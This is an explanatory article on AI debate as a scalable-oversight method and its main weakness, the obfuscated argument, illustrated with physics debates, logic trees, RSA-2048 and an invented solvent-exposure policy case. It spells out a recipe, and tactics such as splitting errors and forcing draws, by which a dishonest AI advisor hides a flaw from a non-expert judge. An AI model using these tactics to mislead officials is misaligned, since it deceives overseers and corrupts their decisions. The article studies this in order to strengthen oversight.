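# Obfuscated arguments in long policy analyses put before non-expert officials

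## Rival AI advisors, argument trees and the official as judge

In AI safety research, debate is a contest in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a less expert judge decides between them. AI systems increasingly produce work that people cannot check unaided, but a person who could not have found an answer may still be able to tell which of two rival arguments is sound. Researchers treat debate as one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Its best-known difficulty is the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion with a faulty step that neither side can locate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes such arguments as a major obstacle for earlier theoretical work.

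Ministers and legislators have long acted as judges of human experts' work. They base decisions on economic models, impact analyses and intelligence estimates that they could not have written and seldom read in full. If AI systems come to draft and contest such documents, officials will be judging a debate and will face the same difficulties as other debate judges.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the idea as a way to train AI systems. Developers often train a system by having people rate what it does, which works as long as people can tell good work from bad. Someone who couldn't make a robot do a backflip can still see whether it did one. On harder tasks the rater needs help, and Irving and colleagues wanted to get it from a second system of about equal strength that had an incentive to find fault.

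Both debaters receive a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's win is the other's loss. Neither has to lie, and both may defend the same answer. In experiments, though, researchers usually assign one debater a true answer and the other a false one, to test whether the honest debater wins.

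Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because of the weather. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side believes that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. All the relevant points and counterpoints form a huge tree, and a debate follows only one path through it. If two strong opponents chose the path, the outcome is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who cannot assess the moves of professional Go players can still count the score at the end.

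All of this depends on the 2018 paper's central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. An informal game illustrates the claim. Two players can see a photograph that the judge cannot, and each may reveal one pixel. Alice says, truthfully, that a certain spot is a cat's green eye. Bob, who has to claim that the animal is a dog, says that the spot is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green above or below the spot, and Bob now needs another lie that fits both the photograph and his first lie. Under the rules, Alice has to expose only one flaw to defeat his argument.

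Irving and colleagues present the claim as a hypothesis to test in each setting. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) criticises the 2018 paper for mentioning the zero-sum game without formalising or analysing it. In the first experiment, which was small, a simple image classifier acted as judge and saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater each named a digit and then took turns picking the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 percent of the images. That fell to 74.4 percent when the dishonest debater did not have to name a digit in advance. Researchers have since used people as judges, and the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives one result.

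The larger ambition for debate came from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In this setting, the human judge is replaced by a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the program can answer the questions in the class P. If a stronger system gives it an answer to check, it can handle NP, the class of questions whose solutions are easy to verify. Letting an opponent object to the answer takes it one level higher, and each further reply adds another. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, the judge reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. It assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, so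 a liar's opponent always knows where the lie is.

### From a large question to one leaf

In late 2019 a team at OpenAI tried the idea with people in every role. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates on tricky physics puzzles between two people who understood the answer, before a judge who did not. They wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, but free-form debates fell short of that target. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or repeated the most appealing part of their case.

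The team responded by making the debate recursive, so that it moves to one disputed subclaim at a time until it reaches something the judge can settle. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims, and each may object to the other's claims. A debater can concede or contest each objection. The next round is entirely about one contested objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

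The procedure uses an argument tree, in which a claim is split into supporting subclaims and each subclaim is split again. The splitting ends at the leaves, which are subclaims small enough for the judge to decide directly. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, require that the subclaims under any claim together imply it. An argument can therefore fail because a subclaim is false or because true subclaims do not imply the claim above them, and a debater must be free to attack either fault.

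Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give a small example. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. To reach nine, it claims that five of them are no higher than 10. The honest debater says there are only four, so the debate turns to those numbers. To defend its count of five, the dishonest debater claims that two primes lie above 5 and no higher than 10. The honest debater says there is one. The judge checks the five numbers from 6 to 10, finds that only 7 is prime, and settles the original question without counting to 20.

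The saving grows quickly with size. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 2ⁿ. Alice states the total and the count in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half in turn, and after n splits they are disputing a single number. For a range of about a million (2²⁰), that takes 20 rounds of simple addition and one test of whether a number is prime. Ten more rounds would cover a range of about a billion.

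The judge can ignore the rest of the tree because an opponent who wants to win could have attacked any part of it and left the rest unchallenged. Barnes and colleagues instruct judges that they may take a claim as true if both debaters accept it. The judge then has to check only the steps along one path and the leaf at its end. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses the same idea in a proof, in which one debater simulates a long computation, the other points to an alleged error, and the verifier inspects only that location.

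The judge may not need to know what the words in the disputed step mean. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never encountered. One debater claims to have found the first mistake. The two debaters narrow the dispute to an inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints", roughly of this form: A is the left adjoint of B, there is only one B, and a thing has only one left adjoint, so there is only one A. If both debaters accept the premises, a judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows.

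An official might be able to read a disputed paragraph of epidemiology in the same way, but only if the opponent can find the mistake. The opponent's silence about a branch is evidence that the branch is sound only if the opponent would have noticed a fault there. Irving and colleagues also worried that people judge arguments partly by whether they already like the conclusion, and that many sound conclusions rest on several pieces of weak evidence taken together, so refuting one piece need not overturn them. For such conclusions, they suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only when its defender has overstated it.

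### What officials read

In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues' example of an answer too long to show a judge whole is a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, a central bank's large-scale purchase of bonds to lower interest rates. The debaters would show the judge small parts of it while most stayed hidden. The AI debaters in such a setting are advisors, an honest one that defends what it believes and a dishonest one that defends an answer it believes or suspects is false. Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly for training, after which a system could simply give its answer, whereas an official with two rival advisors hears the debate and decides based on it.

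An economic model is a set of equations that represents part of an economy. Some of its numbers come from data, and the modeller assumes others. Economists use models to estimate how changing a tax, raising a tariff or building a railway would affect prices, output or employment. Other economists, in ministries, central banks and universities, read the equations, but the minister or legislator who has to decide usually reads a summary with a few headline figures, and perhaps a page on how those figures move when an assumption changes.

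A regulatory impact analysis is a government's written estimate of a proposed rule's costs and benefits. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes it as a way to inform political decision makers about whether and how to regulate, and all its members have adopted some form of it. In *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*, McCabe (2026), who helped write such rules at the Environmental Protection Agency, traces the practice in the United States to an order President Reagan issued in 1981 and says a 1993 order from President Clinton still governs it. Industry predicted what new equipment would cost, outside experts could comment on those predictions, and economists put a dollar value on the asthma attacks, lost workdays and early deaths that cleaner air would prevent. In January 2026 the agency announced that it would stop putting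 dollar values on the health benefits of rules on smog-forming pollutants and fine particles.

The instructions for such analyses are long and can change for political reasons. The White House (2025) ordered the federal budget office to withdraw its 2023 manual, Circular A-4, and restore the 2003 version. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* reports that the office did so in February 2025 and that the withdrawn text was more than 90 pages long. Agency heads and their political superiors read the analyses, as do companies and campaigners who want to change the rule being analyzed.

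A security assessment is a written judgement about a threat, such as another state's weapons or intentions. The most formal American kind is the National Intelligence Estimate. *Intelligence Estimates* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) describes how one or more analysts write a draft, senior officials from all the intelligence agencies negotiate over it, and the agency heads consider the result. An agency that disagrees may record its view in the text or a footnote. The estimate then goes to the President, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees. Its evidence includes informants' reports, intercepted communications and satellite images, much of which the readers will never see.

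### An invented example: the solvent limit

Suppose a government is considering a limit on workers' exposure to an industrial solvent. The case and its figures are invented. The limit would cover 300,000 workers. The dishonest advisor recommends it and says it would prevent 3 cases of a serious disease per 10,000 workers a year, or 90 cases in total. At $10 million a case, the benefit is $900 million a year, against costs of $550 million. The true reduction is half as large.

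| | Dishonest advisor's case | True figures |
|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Cases prevented per 10,000 workers a year | 3 | 1.5 |
| Cases prevented a year | 90 | 45 |
| Benefit at $10 million a case | $900 million | $450 million |
| Cost a year | $550 million | $550 million |
| Net result | gain of $350 million | loss of $100 million |

The judge is an official with no training in epidemiology or economics. The top of the argument tree is easy to follow. Its four subclaims are the number of workers, the reduction in disease, the value of preventing a case and the cost, and the official can check with a pocket calculator that together they imply a gain of $350 million. The advisors disagree only about the reduction in disease. The decision depends on that figure, because the limit pays for itself only if it prevents more than 55 cases a year, or about 1.83 per 10,000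 workers.

That subclaim splits into how much solvent workers breathe now, how much less they would breathe under the limit, and how many cases a given drop in exposure prevents. Each rests on surveys, medical studies and statistical adjustments. If the honest advisor knew that someone had doubled the readings when copying them from one exposure survey, the recursive debate would work as its designers hoped. The advisors would narrow the dispute from the net gain to the reduction in disease, then to present exposure, then to one table, and the official would compare a number in the table with the one in the survey.

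The honest advisor only suspects that the figure of 90 prevented cases a year is wrong, because a disease registry shows about 60 such cases a year among these workers, and a limit cannot prevent more cases than occur. Its rival answers that the registry under-reports, since many doctors never ask what a patient breathes at work. The registry would have to miss at least one case in three for the figure of 90 to be possible, and the official cannot tell whether it does.

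A complete registry would not settle the matter either. If there are 60 cases a year and the limit prevented all of them, the benefit would be $600 million, still $50 million more than the cost. The registry gives the honest advisor a good reason to doubt the estimate of 90 cases, but it does not show which of the surveys, studies and adjustments behind that estimate is wrong.

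## What an obfuscated argument is

The honest advisor in the solvent example faces a difficulty that Barnes and Christiano met in debates about physics and named in late 2020. By their definition, both debaters know that the conclusion of an obfuscated argument is wrong, and the argument has these features:

- A small number of flawed steps makes it invalid.
- It is so large that a debater who works through it in any naive way is unlikely to come across a flaw.
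- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater's best reply is that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano could see no way to tell obfuscated arguments apart from a certain class of honest ones, so judges who learned to reject obfuscated arguments might reject those honest ones too. In an honest argument of this class, both debaters know that the conclusion is right, but the argument is complex and conjunctive, meaning that it needs nearly all of its steps. A fairly small number of flaws could therefore invalidate it, and it is too large for anyone to find them by random search. The dishonest debater claims that such flaws exist but that it cannot tell where they are.

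| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is wrong | The conclusion is right |
| What the critic tells the judge | There is a flaw somewhere, but I can't find it | There is a flaw somewhere, but I can't find it |
| What the judge finds on checking one step | The step is almost always correct | The step is always correct |

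The definition also requires that the honest debater be unable to convince the judge that a critic would have found a flaw if there were one. Otherwise the critic's failure to find one would count in the argument's favour. The claim that a critic would have found a flaw may be false, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true. The debater may also know it is true from long experience with similar problems but be unable to pass that experience on to the judge.

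Later papers often use a shorter definition. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an obfuscated argument as one with a single wrong subclaim that neither debater could find with a feasible amount of computing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that the opponent can do no better than guess at random.

### Physics questions and long trees

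The puzzles in the OpenAI debates came from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. Barnes and colleagues looked for questions that debaters could answer reliably but attentive judges often got wrong, and they avoided questions with one simple, decisive argument. A question about slinkies, the coiled spring toys, caused trouble because videos showed clearly what a slinky does but none of the debaters could explain why.

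The team set its 90 percent target for judges because it wanted a clear and systematic advantage for honesty. Early debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. For later debates, Barnes and Christiano accepted only judges who answered all five questions correctly on a critical reasoning test and missed at least one on an easy physics quiz. They wanted people who could follow an argument but did not know the subject.

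Whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win, the researchers changed the rules to stop it, and obfuscated arguments were the problem that remained. In an early case, Barnes played both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She was confident that, without friction, the water had to travel equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used the Bernoulli principle, by which a fluid's pressure is lower where it moves faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore throw water further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the mistake.

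The honest side could still have relied on the perpetual motion argument, which is shorter and more compelling. But the judge would then have had to weigh two whole arguments about unfamiliar physics, which the team had introduced recursive debate to avoid.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano could write obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They published argument trees for some of them, including the iceberg question, one about a train on a circular track and one about a ball on a string. Near the top of these trees, a reader cannot tell which half contains the mistake. Barnes and Christiano knew of no easy way to find it except by looking at every node.

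The honest arguments were long too. One comparison tree already had about 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The debaters hardly disagreed at the leaves, and in their largest disagreement one put a claim at about 100 percent and the other at 96. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. For a layperson, 97 percent confidence in a statement about buoyancy is good, but it is closer to 96 than to 100, so it would favour the dishonest debater. Another honest tree had more than 20 nodes, and only one branch had reached a leaf. The honest debater would probably have lost at one of the nodes and had to restructure that part of the argument.

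These experiments show less than later accounts suggest. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that the tactic works. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a practised debater could produce them in general. A reader of the 2020 post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that the team had not tested this systematically. Brown-Cohen and colleagues nevertheless write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and may be where debates tend to end up in some settings. The trees are good evidence that capable people can write such arguments about a handful of physics problems, but they don't show how often the arguments mislead judges.

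Barnes also told Filan that an obfuscated argument about mechanics might look suspicious to her because she knows roughly how a sensible mechanics argument goes, but that she would have no idea with quantum physics. Most officials would be in the same position with epidemiology.

### The recipe

Barnes and Christiano set out a procedure for making these arguments:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, which may be true or false.
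2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim is substantial enough to support the answer once the judge assumes it, even if it is false.
4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would claim.
5. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
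6. Do the same again for whichever of those two points the opponent attacks.

If the answer is wrong, either the subclaim is false or it does not imply the answer, and the opponent has to choose which to attack. If the opponent attacks a true subclaim, the dishonest debater gets to defend a true statement. If the opponent attacks the implication when the subclaim is false, the dishonest debater can argue from an unchallenged false premise, which can support many other claims. The opponent has to guess right in every round to keep pursuing the mistake. If each guess has even odds, the chance of six correct guesses in a row is 1 in 64.

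The opponent has to guess because the probability in the second step is 50 percent. If the subclaim were almost certainly false, the opponent would attack it, and if it were almost certainly true, the opponent would attack the implication. The dishonest debater doesn't know which is wrong either, because it chooses a subclaim it is uncertain about and expects an opponent of similar ability to be just as uncertain.

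### One false leaf in four, and one in 64

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, in which one can count the false leaves. It uses the sign ⇒ ("if … then"). The statement A ⇒ F is false only when A is true and F is false.

Let F be a false claim that the dishonest debater has to defend. It picks some statement A with a 50 percent chance of being true, and makes two claims:

- Claim 1: A
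- Claim 2: A ⇒ F

Together they imply F. Since F is false, one of them must be false, but nobody knows which without knowing whether A is true. To defend claim 1, the debater picks another uncertain statement, B, and to defend claim 2 it picks C. The tree now has four leaves:

- Leaf 1.1: B ⇒ A
- Leaf 1.2: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- Leaf 2.1: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- Leaf 2.2: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Suppose A is false. Then A ⇒ F is true, and so are leaves 2.1 and 2.2, because an "if" statement with a true conclusion is always true. The mistake is therefore under claim 1. If B is true, leaf 1.1 is false because it leads from a true statement to a false one, and leaf 1.2 is true because it starts from a false statement. If B is false, leaf 1.1 is true and leaf 1.2 is false.

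If A is true, claim 1 and both its leaves are true, and the mistake is under claim 2. Leaf 2.1 is false if C is true, and leaf 2.2 is false if C is false.

| A | B | C | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | 1.1 |
| False | False | Either | 1.2 |
| True | Either | True | 2.1 |
| True | Either | False | 2.2 |

If A, B and C are independent and each has a 50 percent chance of being true, each leaf has a 1 in 4 chance of being the false one.

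Leaf 1.1 is B ⇒ A rather than B. If the debater supported A with B and B ⇒ A, B could be false even when A was true, and the tree would contain extra false leaves for an opponent to find. With the form that Barnes and Christiano use, a true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim into one true and one false. So if A is false, each level of the tree contains exactly one false claim, however often the debater repeats the split.

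Six levels of splitting give 2⁶ = 64 leaves, of which 63 are true. A judge who checks one leaf at random has a 98.4 percent chance of finding it true, and a judge who checks ten has about a 16 percent chance of finding the false one. Suppose a judge starts out thinking that this tree and an honest one with 64 true leaves are equally likely, then checks 32 leaves at random and finds them all true. This result was certain with the honest tree and had a 50 percent chance with the other, so after reading half of the leaves the judge should be only two-thirds confident that the tree is the honest one.

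The debater built the tree from 63 uncertain statements, one for each split. An opponent who knew whether the six statements on the path to the mistake were true could trace it to its leaf.

The logical version leaves out some of what makes a real argument convincing. Its statements get longer at each level, but the leaves of a real argument tree must be simple enough for the judge to decide. "If B then A" would also sound odd if A and B were unrelated, so it would fail the fourth step of the recipe.

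### Prime factors and the RSA-2048 example

A simpler illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The debate question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. Fast tests can show whether a number is composite, meaning it has smaller prime factors, without finding those factors. No known method can efficiently find the factors of a number like this.

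The honest debater reports that one of these tests classifies RSA-2048 as composite. It supports the test with a two-step proof, arguing first that a certain lemma is true and then that the lemma implies the test is always right about composite numbers. The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below a number X and none above it, choosing X so that a factor seems equally likely on either side.

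The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If it could reliably tell, it could find the factor by repeatedly halving the range. This would take about a thousand steps, because the smaller factor is about 1,024 binary digits long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same example with the range split into any number of intervals, and the honest debater still can't reliably tell which claim is false.

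The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that one of the two steps must be wrong but that it does not know which. As both sides expand their arguments, each debate ends at a statement that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct.

Barnes and Christiano do not believe that this example would cause trouble in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could explain to the judge that finding a mistake in a proof of this kind is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake is good evidence for the proof, while failing to find a factor is no evidence that none exists. Judges could also learn to reject any argument that depends on a famously hard computation. Barnes and Christiano worry more about cases where the difference is hard to see, and point out that incorrect proofs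 have passed as correct for years. Barnes told Filan that a dishonest debater in physics would not need cryptography. It could make several confusing claims and support each with more claims, so that an opponent who was sure one of them was wrong could not say which.

### The solvent claim

The dishonest advisor in the solvent case has to defend its claim that 3 cases are prevented per 10,000 workers a year, when the true figure is 1.5. The details added here are also invented.

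Two surveys have measured how much solvent the workers breathe. One found an average of 40 parts per million and the other found 25, and experts disagree about which is better. The limit is 10 parts per million. If the estimate of 3 cases is right, the survey that found 40 is probably right too. If the estimate is wrong, this survey may be the reason, or the fault may lie elsewhere. That makes it a good choice for the second step of the recipe. The advisor makes two claims:

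- Claim 1: Workers now breathe 40 parts per million on average.
- Claim 2: If they do, the limit prevents 3 cases per 10,000 workers a year.

If the honest advisor attacks claim 1, its rival says that the survey covered a typical mix of workplaces, so 40 is the right average. If the honest advisor attacks claim 2, its rival cites the largest medical study, in which each reduction of 10 parts per million prevented 1 case per 10,000 workers a year. It adds that the limit would cut exposure by 30, from 40 to 10, and so prevent 3 cases.

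A careful analyst might write any of these. The true figure of 1.5 could come from a single fault in any of three places. If workers breathe 25 parts per million now, the drop is only 15 and the limit prevents 1.5 cases. If each reduction of 10 prevents half a case, the limit also prevents 1.5 cases. If employers comply so poorly that exposure falls only to 25, the drop is again 15, with the same result. The disease registry gives the honest advisor a reason to doubt the total, but that reason applies equally to all three parts. Each part rests on further claims about sampling days, smoking among the workers in the study or the cost of ventilation, and after six rounds of splitting there are 64 leaves.

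Barnes and Christiano's definition requires both advisors to know that the conclusion is wrong. This case meets the definition if the registry is good enough to convince both of them that 3 is too high. If the honest advisor only suspects that it is too high, the judge has even less information to rely on.

When the claim is a number, the dishonest side can also divide up the error. Barnes and colleagues imagine debaters who can count the items in a small range exactly but can only estimate the count in a large one. A debater defending a total that is too high splits the range in half, gives each half part of the excess, and repeats this until the pieces are small enough to count. Most of the pieces then have the correct count. If the total was 16 too high and 16 of 4,096 pieces are wrong by one, an opponent who guesses at every split reaches a wrong piece about once in 256 debates.

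A policy estimate is easier to inflate because its figures need not be whole numbers. If the figure of 90 cases were the product of six numbers, the advisor could have made it twice the true figure by setting each number about 12 percent too high. The honest advisor would then have to correct five of the six to bring the total below the 55 cases at which the limit pays for itself. This argument falls outside the 2020 definition, which requires a small number of flawed steps. The honest advisor could correctly say that any of the six is too high, but a 12 percent error is smaller than the gap between the two surveys, and the official might not accept that it was an error.

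### Tactics that look similar

Dishonest debaters in the physics experiments had other ways to win. Barnes and Christiano found rules to deal with several of them, but none of those rules solves the problem of obfuscated arguments.

One tactic was ambiguity, or shifting between two meanings of a phrase. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater claimed that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water would spill over only if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, which it doesn't. The debater can use whichever meaning is more convenient. An opponent can expose the trick by asking whether "the iceberg" includes the air, provided that the debater has to answer before it knows how the opponent will use the answer, as it does under cross-examination.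 But sometimes nobody notices the double meaning. For example, the solvent survey might have measured only people who handle the solvent every day, although the limit covers everyone who works near it. If neither advisor realises that "exposed workers" has two meanings, the estimate contains a flaw that neither can locate, which makes the argument obfuscated. An advisor who is asked which meaning the survey used may then truthfully answer that it doesn't know.

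Evasion is easier to recognise than an obfuscated argument. In another exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a question of its own. A debater with an obfuscated argument has no reason to do this, because it can answer every request for support with two more specific claims. The two are hard to tell apart only when the opponent asks which step is weakest, because "I don't know" is the truth if the argument is obfuscated and is also what an evasive advisor would say. An official could instead ask for the support behind one particular step. The evasive advisor would probably change the subject, while an advisor with an obfuscated argument would supply plausible evidence.

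Some dishonest arguments consist entirely of true statements that together suggest something false. An advisor might point out that cases of the disease fell by half in a neighbouring country after it introduced the same limit, and leave out that the country's oldest factories closed in the same year. An honest advisor who knows about the closures can point this out. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this tactic by letting debaters argue about whether the claims in a round support the answer. That rule does not help if both advisors know about the closures but neither can tell how much of the fall they explain, because "The fall was due to the limit" is then the kind of uncertain subclaim that the recipe calls for.

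A long argument need not be obfuscated. If the honest advisor can find the false number in a 3,000-page analysis, recursive debate will take the official to it quickly. Length can still put the honest side at a disadvantage. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe a question whose answer is "yes" only if every one of a long list of facts holds. The honest debater has to show the judge the whole list, while its opponent only has to avoid helping. If the debate is too short, the honest debater loses even though it knows everything. Whether an argument is obfuscated also depends on the time available. An honest advisor might need a year to find the fault in an economic model but have only a week before the vote. For that vote, the model works as an obfuscated argument, even though the advisor could find the mistake later.

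A dishonest debater may only want to stop the judge from reaching a decision. Kovařík and Carey show how it can raise one plausible objection after another, each taking several rounds to answer, until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression. The honest debater could answer every objection but doesn't have time. An obfuscated argument can also prevent a decision. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes it as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw, and Barnes told Filan that draws worried her as much as dishonest wins, because debate would be useless if it always ended in a draw. The hardest case to classify is an attack on a long argument that is true. If a company tells a minister that a sound analysis of the solvent limit must contain serious errors somewhere, but that it cannot say where, the minister may postpone the limit to have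 the analysis checked. The analysis is not obfuscated, because its conclusion is true, but the company gets its delay because the minister cannot tell the analysis from an obfuscated one.

An honest mistake can produce the same document as an obfuscated argument. Suppose an economist believes that the limit will prevent 90 cases, but the model behind that figure contains an error that nobody can find. This does not meet the 2020 definition, because neither side knows that the conclusion is wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* uses a looser definition that requires only a flaw too hard for either debater to find, and the economist's model would meet that. Many advisors will fall somewhere between honest error and deliberate obfuscation. Someone whose department wants the limit might choose the higher of two surveys, then the more alarming of two medical studies, and believe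 each time that the choice was reasonable. The recipe starts from an answer that may or may not be true, so a person can follow most of it without deciding to deceive anyone.

Finally, the dishonest advisor may have planted the flaw itself, for example by doubling the exposure survey's readings. It knows where the flaw is, so the argument is not obfuscated. Barnes and colleagues assume that AI debaters are copies of each other and that each knows everything the other knows, so the honest debater would also know about the doubled readings. A ministry that hears advisors from two different companies cannot assume this, and the honest advisor may be as unable to find the flaw as it would be in an obfuscated argument. But a record of the original readings would expose the flaw. The distinction is less clear if the dishonest advisor runs its model with several hundred combinations of defensible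 assumptions and reports only the highest result. It knows that the result is probably too high, because it picked the highest one on purpose. It can see which assumptions raise the figure, but it does not know which of them are false. By the 2020 definition, that is an obfuscated argument if the honest advisor also knows that the result is too high and cannot find the false assumption either.

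## Why an honest opponent may fail to find the flaw

Some analyses invite obfuscated arguments far more than others. An analysis is exposed to them when four conditions hold together:

1. The opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but not where.
2. The support is too large to check in full.
3. One failed step reverses the conclusion.
4. No independent check exists that the judge can follow.

The honest advisor could win the solvent debate if any one of the conditions were removed. It might know which exposure table was wrong, or the analysis might be short enough to check line by line. The estimate of cases prevented might rest on several separate studies, so that no single mistake could double it. Or a complete disease registry might show only 50 cases a year among these workers, fewer than the 55 the limit must prevent to pay for itself.

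### Knowing that something is wrong

It seems odd that an honest advisor could know a conclusion is false without knowing why. Whatever convinced the advisor ought to convince the judge too, so the advisor could present that reason instead of addressing the faulty chain of argument.

An honest opponent can explain a doubt to an official when the reason for it is short and the official can assess it, but often the reason is long and hard for the official to assess. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90 percent confident in an answer far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step. Much of an expert's confidence comes from experience. An economist who has watched many forecasts of one kind fail may be right to distrust the next one, but the official has no way to check that judgement.

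An expert's experience may also not lead them to the flaw. The dishonest side decides how to break its claim into parts, and it can choose parts that have little to do with how the expert reached the opposite view. For example, an epidemiologist may know roughly how much disease a solvent causes but have no opinion on whether a survey team visited the factories on typical days.

AI advisors may know things in the same way. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computing power than from knowing facts about the world that people have not learned. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The general problem looks too hard for any computer, and they think AlphaFold succeeds because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature. A system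 like that can have a good answer without a chain of steps that leads to it.

An advisor's own doubts may not help it search for the flaw either. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents re-run the code behind published research and then state how confident they were in their results. The agents succeeded 93 percent of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1 percent. None was better than chance at telling its correct results from its wrong ones.

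### Debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 result, that a limited judge could settle any question in PSPACE, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. The judge has little to do only because the debaters have done an enormous amount of work beforehand, as the debate about counting primes shows. If the range runs up to 2²⁰, about a million, an ordinary computer can count the primes in both halves, so Bob knows which of Alice's counts is wrong. If the range runs up to 2²⁰⁰, a number with 61 digits, the debate is still short, with 200 rounds of simple addition. But no computer could count the primes in either half, so Bob could not tell which count was wrong unless it was far off.

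Barnes and Christiano assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power when they showed that cross-examination could extend debate to NEXP, a complexity class at least as large as PSPACE. They did not expect this of real debaters, but they hoped that a trained system could use compact ways of thinking in place of a huge argument, and that a debate would spell out only the part the judge needed to see. After the physics experiments, they called this hope overly optimistic.

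Researchers concluded that debaters with realistic computing power can support only conclusions in a smaller class called MA, for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin writes one proof of manageable length. Arthur has limited time but can toss coins to decide what to check, and he accepts or rejects the proof with a small chance of error. MA is close to NP, so limited debaters can support only what they could write out and check, and the judge loses most of the benefit of hearing the two sides answer each other.

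That is still more than an official could check alone. Barnes and Christiano expect that debate could let people rely on arguments too large for them to understand unaided, provided the arguments are small compared with the computing power used to train the debaters. But if developers can check that many steps, they could do without an elaborate debate. Each side could write out its whole argument, and an automated checker trained to imitate a human judge could check it.

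Lechner and colleagues have a more basic doubt about the PSPACE result. They think no physical computer is likely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems, however intelligent the system running on it. PSPACE includes every NP problem, so on their view the 2018 result describes debaters that nobody can build.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a form of debate they called doubly-efficient because it limits both the number of human judgements and the computing that the honest side has to do.

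Suppose a ministry wants to combine the results of 60 medical studies of a solvent. One advisor writes out the analysis as a list of steps that a person could judge, such as whether study 17 has a serious flaw, how much disease it found and how much weight it deserves in the average. The other advisor reads the list and names a step it believes is wrong. The official, or an expert the official trusts, rules only on that step. The number of human rulings is the same whether the list has a hundred steps or a hundred thousand. The honest advisor does only slightly more work than the analysis required, however much computing power its rival uses.

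An obfuscated argument fails under these rules because the honest advisor can predict how a person would judge each step, so it knows which one is wrong. This requires someone to write out the complete argument in steps that a person can judge. An AI advisor may reach its answer by a much shorter route that no person could follow. If it takes 1,000 steps of its own, and explaining each one to a person takes 1,000 steps, the written argument has a million steps.

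The advisor could reduce a million steps to 2,000 by writing out only its own 1,000, letting the opponent pick one, and then explaining that one in full. But the opponent would have to know which step to pick. If neither advisor knows the answers to those steps, the dishonest one can fill them in so that exactly one is false, and the opponent again faces an obfuscated argument. Prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent states probabilities instead of naming a flaw, is a later attempt to avoid this problem.

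### Reading all thousand pages

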